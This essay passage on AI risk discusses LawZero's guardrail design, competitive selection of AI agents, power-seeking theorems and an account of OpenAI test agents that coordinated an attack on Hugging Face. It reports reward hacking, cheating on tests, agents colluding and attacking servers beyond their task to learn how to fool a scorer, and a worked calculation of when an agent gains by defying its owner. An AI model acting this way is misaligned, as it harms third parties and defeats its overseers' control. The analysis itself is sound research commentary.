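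The other difference is that training would never reward the Predictor for what its answers cause. A forecast that a timber merchant will go bankrupt might scare away the merchant's customers and so come true. If developers rewarded a system for how its published forecasts turned out, it could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. The Predictor would be trained only on fixed data, so it could gain nothing by influencing events. Unlike Byrnes's system, it could still predict the effects of its own answers when asked.

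The guardrail depends on this ability. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define it for a harmful event that the designers specify. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software asks the Predictor how likely the harm is if it releases the answer and how likely it is otherwise. It withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α,

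where α is a threshold and the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).

The same test can apply to an action. Suppose the furniture maker has a 1 per cent chance of losing money to fraud this month if its purchasing agent leaves a new supplier's invoice unpaid, and a 3 per cent chance if the agent pays it. Paying roughly triples the odds of a loss, which raises the log-odds by 1.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block the payment. *AI Safety* (2026) uses the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch, and recommends adding other, partly independent controls.

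Long tasks are harder to check in this way. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, and each looks harmless but raises the odds of harm by 1 per cent. If the effects compound, the odds end up about 21,000 times higher. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk, and say that anyone who deploys the system must also work out how the small risks combine.

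Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The definition of R groups possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. In practice, nobody can compute either number directly.

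Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. One wrong belief about what harms people could cause thousands of the errors at once, so the real share could be far larger.

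### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. A year later it had about 40 employees and had not settled on a product, as Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components.

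The published work is still mostly theory. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the software that would convert the training data, but they do not supply it, and they leave experimental tests of their assumptions to future work. LawZero's research page includes an experiment in which existing language models detected disturbances to their internal activity, but no trained Scientist AI.

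Nobody can measure how the Predictor would perform against an ordinary model until a Predictor has been trained. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues mathematically that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", where accuracy means the accuracy of predictions. A company choosing between the Predictor and an agent would also want to know how much work each gets done and at what price.

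The guardrail needs computing power to make two risk estimates for each action, and needs more if it makes them more carefully by averaging over several possible explanations. False alarms could be a bigger problem than the extra computing. If the guardrail wrongly blocked 1 per cent of actions, an agent working through 500 steps would stop about five times per job. Developers might also struggle to reuse existing methods, since *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts to make AI safe by design differ significantly from the standard way of training leading models.

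Companies would have reason to add Scientist AI to their agents as a guardrail if it were cheap and accurate enough, even if it could not outperform those agents. Programmers gladly accept Anthropic's automatic classifier in Claude Code because it saves them from approving every command, which suggests that there is a market for such checks. A better guardrail would therefore probably make delegation more common as well as safer.

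Competition could also lead a developer to make the Predictor part of an agent by putting it inside the kind of outer loop that Tallinn described to Karnofsky. LawZero is working on agentic extensions. Bengio and colleagues want any agency to be in separate code that people can inspect, with the guardrail checking its actions. This may prevent the Predictor from having hidden aims of its own, but the combined system could still pursue the aims people give it, and the theorem doesn't cover that system's safety. The result would still be an agent, though possibly one less likely to be misaligned.

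### Firms' own reasons to keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually, over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Their argument doesn't depend on a new kind of AI. They expect firms to have good reasons to control AI, since a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be good business. A system also has to do well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If the furniture maker's system took an instruction to buy the cheapest timber literally and ordered rotten boards, the company would be unlikely to give it access to the administrator's account.

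A little arithmetic shows why unreliable autonomy is expensive. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it:

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right fails at almost a fifth of 20-step jobs, so a firm has reason to have someone check the agent's work along the way. Waymo's success over Cruise also fits this argument.

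But the same table shows how quickly this reason can weaken. If mistakes become ten times rarer, the agent completes 98 per cent of the 20-step jobs, and the firm may stop checking its work or give it longer jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor would not necessarily object to less checking. They use "control" to mean much more than human approval, including audits, restricted access, automatic monitoring and cut-outs that stop a system when something goes wrong. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and controlling it. A firm can therefore keep control in their sense without having people approve the agent's actions, roughly as Anthropic did when it replaced approval prompts with a classifier.

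Their prediction of slow change matches aviation and medicine but not AI research, where Claude came to lead a substantial share of Anthropic's work within months.

Their argument is strongest for failures that a company notices and suffers for, such as the break-ins that led OpenAI to restrict its agents. It is weaker for a system that performs well until someone tries to replace it, because the company sees no warning in the system's record. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. But if the furniture maker's system has bought good timber for three years, the company has good commercial reason to give it a larger budget, and can't tell from those purchases whether the system would let a technician switch it off.

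## Does competition favour systems with goals of their own?

A company that copies an AI purchasing system because the system buys timber cheaply also copies its other traits, including ones nobody has tested. If one of those traits helps the system win customers, it will spread whether or not anyone wants it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), the best-known version of this argument, predicts that competition will make the most influential AI agents selfish, even if some developers manage to build altruistic ones.

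### Selection without biology

Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection:

1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Retention: each generation tends to resemble the one before.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

None of them requires genes, so they can also hold for ideas, languages or software. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Microsoft's Internet Explorer was slow and failed on many newer websites, so it lost its users to Google's Chrome. Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the technology underneath Chrome.

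AI seems to meet all three conditions. Models vary because companies adapt them to different jobs and give them different instructions. Developers reuse the data and training methods that worked last time, so even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors. Customers buy more of the systems that are cheaper or more accurate. Hendrycks adds that the speed of evolution depends on how quickly one generation follows another, which can be very quickly for software.

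Meeting the conditions does not determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks's main example is the side-constraint, a limit on how an agent may pursue its goal. An agent ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may obey the law almost all the time, but it does better on the rare occasions when breaking it is advantageous.

Suppose the furniture maker's agent has to get rid of a drum of old varnish. Legal disposal costs 2,000 euros, and the fine for dumping is 20,000 euros. If the authorities catch one dumper in twenty, the expected fine is 1,000 euros, and an agent that weighs fines against profits will dump the varnish. Its owner saves 1,000 euros a drum on average and can undercut a rival whose agent never breaks the law. If the authorities catch one in five, the expected fine is 4,000 euros, so legal disposal is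 cheaper and the owner loses that advantage.

This is a good reason to expect lawless agents where enforcement is weak, but a poor reason to expect agents with goals of their own. The agent that dumps varnish is serving its owner, and nothing in the example gives it a motive to resist being replaced.

Another of Hendrycks's examples comes closer. He imagines two systems, one that is easy to switch off and one so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be a serious nuisance. When managers make cuts, they remove the easy one, and later versions are modelled on the other. Over time, a growing share of the systems in use will be hard to remove, even if none of them has goals of its own.

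Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a similarly broad sense. Behaviour is selfish if it spreads a system's own design, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. An AI that takes over a person's job can be selfish even if it has no concept of a person. By that definition, competition very probably favours selfish AI, because businesses buy AI to take over work. But the rule that orders 2,000 screws whenever stock runs low would also be selfish if it replaced a stock clerk. Hendrycks notes that selfishness in this sense need not involve seeking power or even self-preservation, since an agent that hoards everything may spread less than one that helps similar agents. The sequential view requires a narrower claim, that competition favours systems that steer towards outcomes their users did not choose.

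### Could evolution make AI cooperative?

Evolution also produces cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether it could do so between AI and people. Vampire bats, for example, feed hungry neighbours, who may return the favour. An AI about as capable as a person might gain from such exchanges, but he expects a far more capable one to gain little, just as people gain little from cooperating with ravens.

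Animals also help their relatives. According to a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping spreads if

r × b > c,

where r is how closely the two animals are related, b is the benefit to the one that receives help and c is the cost to the one that gives it. A gazelle that warns its sisters of a lion (r = ½) can spread its genes this way if the warning does them more than twice as much good as it does the gazelle harm. Between people and AI systems, r is roughly zero. Hendrycks points out that we are much more closely related to cows, and that we would not like AI to treat us as we treat cows. If kinship did affect AI, it would lead AI systems to favour one another.

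This seems right about systems that spread on their own, but dogs are a counterexample for systems that people choose. Dogs are not closely related to their owners, yet obedience has spread among dogs because people decide which ones breed.

### How fast a trait spreads

An early reply on an economics blog, Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), objected that Hendrycks had made his case in words although evolutionary biology and economics are both full of formal models. He does mention one piece of mathematics without writing it out. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

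Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄.

Here z is the amount of the trait a system has, and z̄ is its average over all systems. The number of successors a system leaves is w, and w̄ is its average. Δz is the difference between a system's trait and its successors' trait, and E is an average over all systems. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors.

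A trait can become more common in two ways. Systems that have it may leave more successors, which is selection. Successors may also have more of it than the systems they came from, for example because developers increased it on purpose.

Suppose agents make up 10 per cent of the AI systems in use and tools the other 90 per cent, and that an agent leaves 1.2 successors per quarter for every one that a tool leaves. Let z be 1 for an agent and 0 for a tool, and count a tool as leaving one successor. Then w̄ is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.02, and the covariance is 0.12 − 1.02 × 0.1 = 0.018. If agents leave only agents as successors and tools leave only tools, the second term is zero. The agents' share therefore rises by 0.018/1.02, or about 1.8 percentage points, in the first quarter.

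Small steps like this add up. The ratio of agents to tools starts at one to nine and grows by a factor of 1.2 each quarter. Agents reach half of all deployments when 1.2ⁿ = 9, which takes about 12 quarters, or three years. If the ratio grows by a factor of only 1.05 each quarter, they need about 45 quarters, or more than 11 years.

Hendrycks writes that once the three conditions hold, some selection is certain and only its intensity is in doubt. The intensity matters because it affects how long governments have to respond. In the example, a government that notices an unwelcome trend could pass several laws if it has 11 years, but perhaps only one if it has three years.

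### Agents that spread and goals that do not

The calculation tracks only the growth of agents. Selection spreads whatever traits accompany adoption, which could well be autonomy combined with obedience.

Suppose that out of every 100 systems at the start, 90 are tools, eight are agents that pursue their users' aims, and two are misaligned agents. In one case customers notice how the misaligned agents behave and dislike it, so these grow no faster than tools, while the aligned agents grow 1.25 times as fast as tools. In the other case customers notice nothing. The misaligned agents get slightly better results by cutting corners and grow 1.3 times as fast as tools, compared with 1.2 times for the aligned ones. After 12 quarters the shares, rounded to whole numbers, are:

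| | At the start | If customers notice | If customers do not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 90% | 43% | 43% |
| Aligned agents | 8% | 56% | 34% |
| Misaligned agents | 2% | 1% | 22% |

Agents take about 57 per cent of the market in both cases, so figures on the spread of agents, such as Stein's download counts, are no evidence about whether competition favours agents with goals of their own. In terms of the Price equation, adoption can covary positively with autonomy and negatively with misalignment.

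Buyers have a reason to avoid misaligned agents, since a furniture maker does not want timber it never asked for. But they can choose only by what they see. Hendrycks points out that a product sells better if it is useful, but also if it merely appears useful. When people rate an AI's answers during training, they reward what they believe to be true, so where they are mistaken, they reward the AI for agreeing with them.

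A trait that gives no advantage can also spread if it comes with one that does. Hendrycks's history of AI contains an example, though he uses it to show that competition erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could read. Later systems taught themselves, played far better and were much harder to understand. Developers accepted this opacity, which no customer had asked for, because it came with better performance. They might accept an unintended aim in the same way if the best available model had one, but they knew about the opacity and might not know about the aim.

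### Breeding AI like dogs

The fullest published reply to Hendrycks is *The Selfish Machine?* by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that these conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Wild animals tend to be selfish because nobody decides which of them will breed. Dog breeders choose which dogs breed, and they have often selected for meekness and killed dogs that attacked people. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they aren't enough to predict whether AI systems will be selfish or meek.

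Engineers likewise decide which AI models to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich add that the result depends on what the breeders want, and that some have bred dogs to fight. An army that selects the deadliest drones is also breeding for deadliness.

Hendrycks had anticipated this objection in an appendix. He thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection matters little here, because developers in a competitive market choose whatever keeps them competitive. If one developer breeds a selfish trait out of an agent and the agent becomes less successful, another will sell the version that still has it.

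Boudry and Friederich answer that competitive markets can also reward safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades, although early critics expected competition to produce cheap and dangerous reactors. These examples show that competition need not ruin safety, but governments regulate both industries strictly, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the market would have produced alone.

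The bigger weakness in the comparison with dogs is that a breeder can see whether a dog bites. Boudry and Friederich quote a passage in which Darwin contrasts breeding with nature: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". An AI system's aim is not visible in this sense if it shows only when someone tries to replace the system. Boudry and Friederich also compare today's AI engineers, who understand little of what goes on inside their models, to breeders who knew nothing of genetics and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

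An AI that understood how people choose between models might hide the traits they would reject, which a poisonous potato cannot do. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so selection could not be the source of its selfishness. They also doubt that deception could build up gradually over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring if training produces the unintended aim in some other way. They acknowledge that their argument does not rule out a catastrophe of that kind.

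The comparison also assumes that people will keep doing the breeding. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research, so AI plays some part in producing its own successors. Boudry and Friederich argue that the process would not be blind if AI systems were in charge of their own development, because they would select with foresight, perhaps more than people do. That foresight would not protect people if it served aims other than their own.

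### Copies that nobody controls

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. AI systems could evolve much as wild animals do if they "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human control and compete for computing power and money.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, took up this case in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody manages. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their suggestion that the point at which AI can evolve towards ever greater complexity may matter more than the point at which it matches human intelligence; a virus, for example, can endanger people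 without being intelligent.

In an ecosystem, even attempts to remove the copies are a form of selection. Suppose a million copies of a rogue program are running, and 100 of them happen to differ in a way that makes them hard to find. Each clean-up deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones:

| | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
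| After one clean-up | 9,999 | 50 | 0.5% |
| After two | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| After three | 1 | 12 or 13 | over 90% |

The clean-ups leave hardly any copies, but if the survivors multiply again, nearly all of the new population will be hard to find. Antibiotics produce resistant bacteria in the same way. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an essay by Boudry, mentions that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, in centuries of trying. Competition to survive the clean-ups would favour self-preserving behaviour directly, whatever customers preferred.

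The disagreement is about how close such conditions are. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute to which one of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry belongs, announced that AI agents may soon lead to systems that meet every criterion for genuine Darwinian evolution. Boudry thinks the three researchers overstate how near this is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying affordable measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is a reason to prepare early, but it doesn't show that the danger is near. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds, and they propose an "evolvability risk assessment"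 for AI deployments.

Developers still seem to select commercial agents the way breeders select animals. When a model starts a thousand sub-agents to write an operating system, a company pays for the computers, and the sub-agents leave no descendants when the job is over. Lessons from the job may shape the next model, but the developers decide how.

### Goals as a way to finish the job

Developers may also deliberately build goal-directed systems because such systems do the work better. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives three reasons to expect AI that makes plans and understands its own situation, including what would happen if someone switched it off.

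Carlsmith's main reason is usefulness. Selling a product, running an experiment or winning a war involves choosing actions for their effects in a complicated world that offers few chances to practise. A system that cannot do this leaves much of the most valuable work to people.

Carlsmith's next reason is that, with the available techniques, the cheapest way to automate many small jobs may be to train one general planner and adapt it to each, even if none of the jobs needs a planner. Similarly, if the only cheap wood is flammable, carpenters will make flammable tables for customers who don't care whether their tables burn.

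A system trained hard enough on some other task, such as predicting text, might also develop planning internally because planning helps with that task, and its developers might not be able to tell.

Carlsmith is cautious about assuming that useful AI systems must plan. Translating text and classifying proteins do not seem to require planning, and he thinks people have often been wrong to argue that AI must do a task the way humans do. In 2021 he pointed out that it was unclear whether the language models of the time planned anything when they wrote code. He wrote that he would take substantial comfort from learning that systems that plan were not especially useful. The products sold since then provide little evidence of that. Laboratories now advertise agents that work for days, and an agent can hardly finish such a job without changing its plan when part of it fails.

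Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the ability to finish long tasks and the tendency to pursue goals are almost the same thing. He says an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, regardless of what it feels. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it kept making its way to the fruit bowl and plugging itself back in. Things go wrong in any long project, and a system that switched to a new goal after each setback would seldom finish. Soares therefore thinks it is nearly contradictory to expect AI to complete long projects without wanting anything in this sense.

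Customers who pay for finished jobs will clearly pay for persistence, but the argument so far leaves open what goal the system will pursue. Soares also claims, with much less argument, that this goal need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, but it produced people who want good meals and the admiration of their friends, and who use contraception. A purchasing system trained to keep a factory supplied might likewise end up pursuing full warehouses, because the two went together throughout its training. Nobody could tell the two goals apart from the results until the company decided to keep less stock.

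### Whether the AI itself needs the goal

Rohin Shah, who hoped to find efficient systems without goals, agrees that people want AI in order to achieve their own goals. But he points out that this requires only the person and the AI *together* to be goal-directed. The furniture maker could tell its agent each morning what to buy, and the agent could plan cleverly, but only until that evening. If the company switched from tables to beds, the agent would switch too, because its only aim would be to do what the company currently wants.

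Shah does not say that this would be safe, because a powerful planner can do a lot of harm in a day. He also expects people to leave most decisions to an AI that is much more intelligent than they are, which would look goal-directed anyway. Competition adds to the difficulty, because a company that gives its agent fresh instructions every morning may pay more for timber than a rival whose agent can plan for a whole year.

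Training may somewhat discourage long-term aims. Reinforcement learning usually divides practice into episodes and scores each one separately. If an episode is a month of purchasing, an agent that spends it winning over suppliers for next year will score badly, and training will weaken that habit. One participant in the discussion of Shah's argument doubted that this is reliable. An agent could learn that cheap timber is good without learning that next month's cheap timber doesn't count. Longer jobs also call for longer episodes, so customer demand for agents that can run year-long projects gives developers a reason to reward planning over a year.

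There is also a theoretical argument that advanced AI will tend towards goals because inconsistent preferences lead to losses. Suppose a purchasing system will pay 10 euros to exchange oak for ash, 10 to exchange ash for beech, and 10 to exchange beech for oak. A merchant can make all three trades with it and leave it with the same oak and 30 euros less. The way to rule out such losses is to score every outcome consistently and choose the action with the highest average score. Economists call this maximising expected utility, and it sounds a lot like having a goal.

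Shah objected that any behaviour maximises *some* score. A robot that twitches on the floor is consistent if it values exactly that series of twitches. Consistency therefore doesn't imply the kind of goals that should worry anyone.

Katja Grace, in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, replies that a system can be inconsistent on the inside even if an outsider can find an explanation that makes its behaviour look consistent. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the afternoon. The other is stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same, but the second couple will probably settle their conflict and drive off. A system with conflicting preferences also has a reason to change, and its owners have a reason to change it. If the furniture maker refuses to pay 13 euros for a board and its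 agent then buys one for 15 only because of the day of the week, someone will repair the agent.

Grace guesses that this pressure pushes systems towards goals, but she stresses that nobody knows how strongly. People still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of such pressure. Shah has responded that he meant something different from the claim she answers. In any case, the pressure favours consistency rather than any particular set of aims. A company that stops its agent from buying expensive boards on Tuesdays will presumably bring it closer to the company's own preferences, so here the pressure would make the agent both more goal-directed and better aligned.

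### What training does to an AI's aims

As well as choosing between finished systems, developers change each system before they release the next version. These changes belong in the second term of the Price equation. In the case where customers noticed nothing, misaligned agents grew 1.3 times as fast as tools, and aligned agents grew 1.2 times as fast. If retraining turned one in 13 misaligned agents into an aligned one each quarter, it would cancel that advantage, since 1.3 × 12/13 = 1.2. A modest amount of retraining could therefore offset a modest competitive pressure towards misalignment, provided that the retraining works and does not create new misalignment elsewhere.

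Training can also give a system an aim that nobody intended. Hendrycks describes an AI trained to play a boat-racing game. Its developers rewarded it for hitting targets along the course, expecting this to teach it to race. Instead, it learned to circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the course, but it scored more points than agents that hit the targets in order.

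Anyone watching the boat could see the problem, but a developer who chose agents by their scores alone would have kept the one that went in circles. The covariance in the Price equation would then be between behaviour and score, so good behaviour would spread only to the extent that it correlated with a high score.

Good behaviour in training may also fail to carry over to new situations. Shah wrote, before today's agents existed, that systems trained by reinforcement learning repeated what had worked before and typically did not generalise beyond the situations they had trained in. If this is true of honesty or obedience in newer systems, developers will find these traits harder to select for than dog breeders did. That would not show that the systems have goals of their own, because a system whose training fails to carry over may simply behave erratically. A purchasing agent that has learned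 honesty only from invoices might misreport a delivery date for no purpose, or to stop the company from changing suppliers, and one false date would not be enough to tell which.

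## Would such systems try to seize power?

A purchasing agent that misreports a delivery date misleads its owner without taking control of anything. For the sequential view to be right, some agents must go further and keep power that people want back. The usual reason for expecting this is instrumental power-seeking, which can arise even if no one builds an agent that values power for its own sake.

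### How a goal becomes a reason to resist

Suppose training has left the furniture maker's agent with the aim of keeping the warehouses full. More money and wider access to the company's software would help with this, as with almost any aim, and the agent can't fill warehouses if it is switched off. An agent that plans well enough to notice this has a reason to acquire money and access and to stay in operation. But the company may want to spend the money on something else or replace the agent, and the agent would then either comply with the company or defy it.

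Let O be what the agent achieves by complying, S what it achieves if its defiance succeeds, and p the chance of success. Let K be how much weight it gives to the wrongness of defying the company. If it achieves nothing when it fails, defiance is the better plan when

p × S − K > O.

Suppose the company will replace the agent in a week with a system that keeps less stock. The agent gets one more week of full warehouses if it complies, but it could get ten years of them, or 520 weeks, if it locks the company out.

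| What the agent's aim covers | Weight it gives to not defying the company | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This week's stock | None | Defiance never pays |
| Ten years' stock | None | 0.2% |
| Ten years' stock | As much as 300 full weeks | 58% |
| Ten years' stock | As much as 520 full weeks | Defiance never pays |

So a reason to acquire resources becomes a reason to seize power only under further conditions. The agent's aim must reach beyond its present task, and it must have few internal constraints. It must also understand its own situation, since an agent that doesn't know about the replacement has nothing to resist. (This one handles the company's email, so it might well find out.)

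Finally, the agent needs a real chance of success. The furniture maker could unplug the server and phone the bank, so the agent's chance may be below even 0.2 per cent. Access that people have already delegated to the agent could raise that chance. The calculation also assumes that the agent weighs everything on a single scale, which real systems may not do.

### What the theorems prove

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who cite instrumental power-seeking as a threat to humanity conflate claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue it. The argument for catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad, a philosopher,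 observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people and the law, which makes his K large in the calculation above.

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will tend to seek power. The best-known attempt is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in 2021. They define the power of a situation s as

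Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward the agent gets in situation s, and V\*(s) is the total reward that the best possible plan would collect from there on. γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Roughly, power is how well the agent can expect to do from situation s if it doesn't yet know which reward function it will have.

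Suppose an agent can either accept permanent shutdown or stay on and choose between two other permanent outcomes. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. Averaged over all six, the agent's power is about 2.7 if it stays on and 2 if it shuts down. If staying on led to 99 possible outcomes instead of two, shutdown would be best in only one case in 100.

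Turner and colleagues prove that if one situation offers all the options of another and more, then at least as many ways of reassigning the same rewards give the first more power as give it less. An agent with randomly assigned rewards will therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

The first of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorem is about keeping options open, which is very different from disempowering anyone. An agent that puts itself in the best position to save whales also has power by this definition. Turner and colleagues suggest that the best plans would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but only as a conjecture.

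He also shows that the same counting can lead to a reassuring conclusion. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown outcome with a "Dreamland" that the agent can never leave, containing 98 harmless outcomes such as different ways of counting sheep. If there are only two outcomes outside, the best of the 100 is in Dreamland 98 per cent of the time, so most agents would go there. Either this is an easy way to make agents safe, or a sensible agent would see that all the dreams amount to much the same thing as shutdown, in which case counting outcomes is not a good guide to what agents will do.

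His last objection seems to me the most damaging to the theorem, because it concerns where goals come from.

Developers don't assign rewards at random. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most ways of rearranging his values would make him a criminal, but it doesn't follow that he came close to becoming one. Giving him the options of blackmail and murder wouldn't make him any more likely to choose them. Thorstad (2024) had already objected, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, that the power-seeking theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents.

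The best reply is to include training in the mathematical model, as Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár did in 2023. They assumed that an agent learns one of the many goals that fit the rewards it received in training, and proved that it would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers part of the objection, but the result depends on simplifying assumptions about which of those goals the agent learns.

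The claim Thorstad argues against is also stronger than the fourth link in the sequential view, which requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power. If one agent in 10,000 would defy its owner, a million agents would include 100 that would. But an agent that keeps control of a timber budget is still very far from disempowering humanity, so this reply to Thorstad supports the fourth link more than it supports predictions of catastrophe.

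### Knowing that something is wrong

Thorstad also doubts that training will produce agents whose goals are misaligned enough to be catastrophic. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours so it can test treatments on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. He argues that systems trained on most of human knowledge are unlikely to misunderstand their instructions so badly.

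That is a fair answer to Russell's example, but a system can recognise that something is wrong and do it anyway. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes models that cheated on its tests even though their written reasoning showed they knew users didn't want this. A much larger incident a year later showed the same gap between knowledge and behaviour.

### The attack on Hugging Face

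In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise requires an agent to break into a practice program through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. But they shared a store of software packages, and agents with impossible exercises found they could leave messages for one another there.

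METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the nonprofit Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and gained access to private records on its servers.

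According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators, the agents had found a way to produce the proof for any exercise within four hours, so they didn't need Hugging Face for the answers. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject a proof obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

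When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in. METR found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running at the same time, and Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later.

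For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The records were far too long to read, so the investigators relied on AI to analyse them, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol. That model also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the attackers' point of view. Nearly all the other agents ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not question. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from the report. Some readers who discussed the report on the forum LessWrong argued that such an investigation can't be called independent. The report's counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than its account of the agents'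 motives.

### Overreach and a lasting aim

These agents seized power in a small way by taking control of servers against the owner's will. As the instrumental argument predicts, they collected passwords, internet access and control of other computers because these might help with their exercises, which had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

The agents don't seem to have aimed to keep that control, though. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating apparently lost interest in the attack when it found no link between Hugging Face and the exercises. After the company revoked the agents' access, those that METR quotes mostly waited or told the others that the passwords no longer worked. Their behavior was task overreach, in which an agent goes beyond what people have allowed in order to finish a job. An agent with a lasting aim to hold power would have a reason to keep the servers after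 the job was over.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It uses "sabotage" only for autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and excludes lesser misbehaviour such as writing a program that merely passes the known tests.

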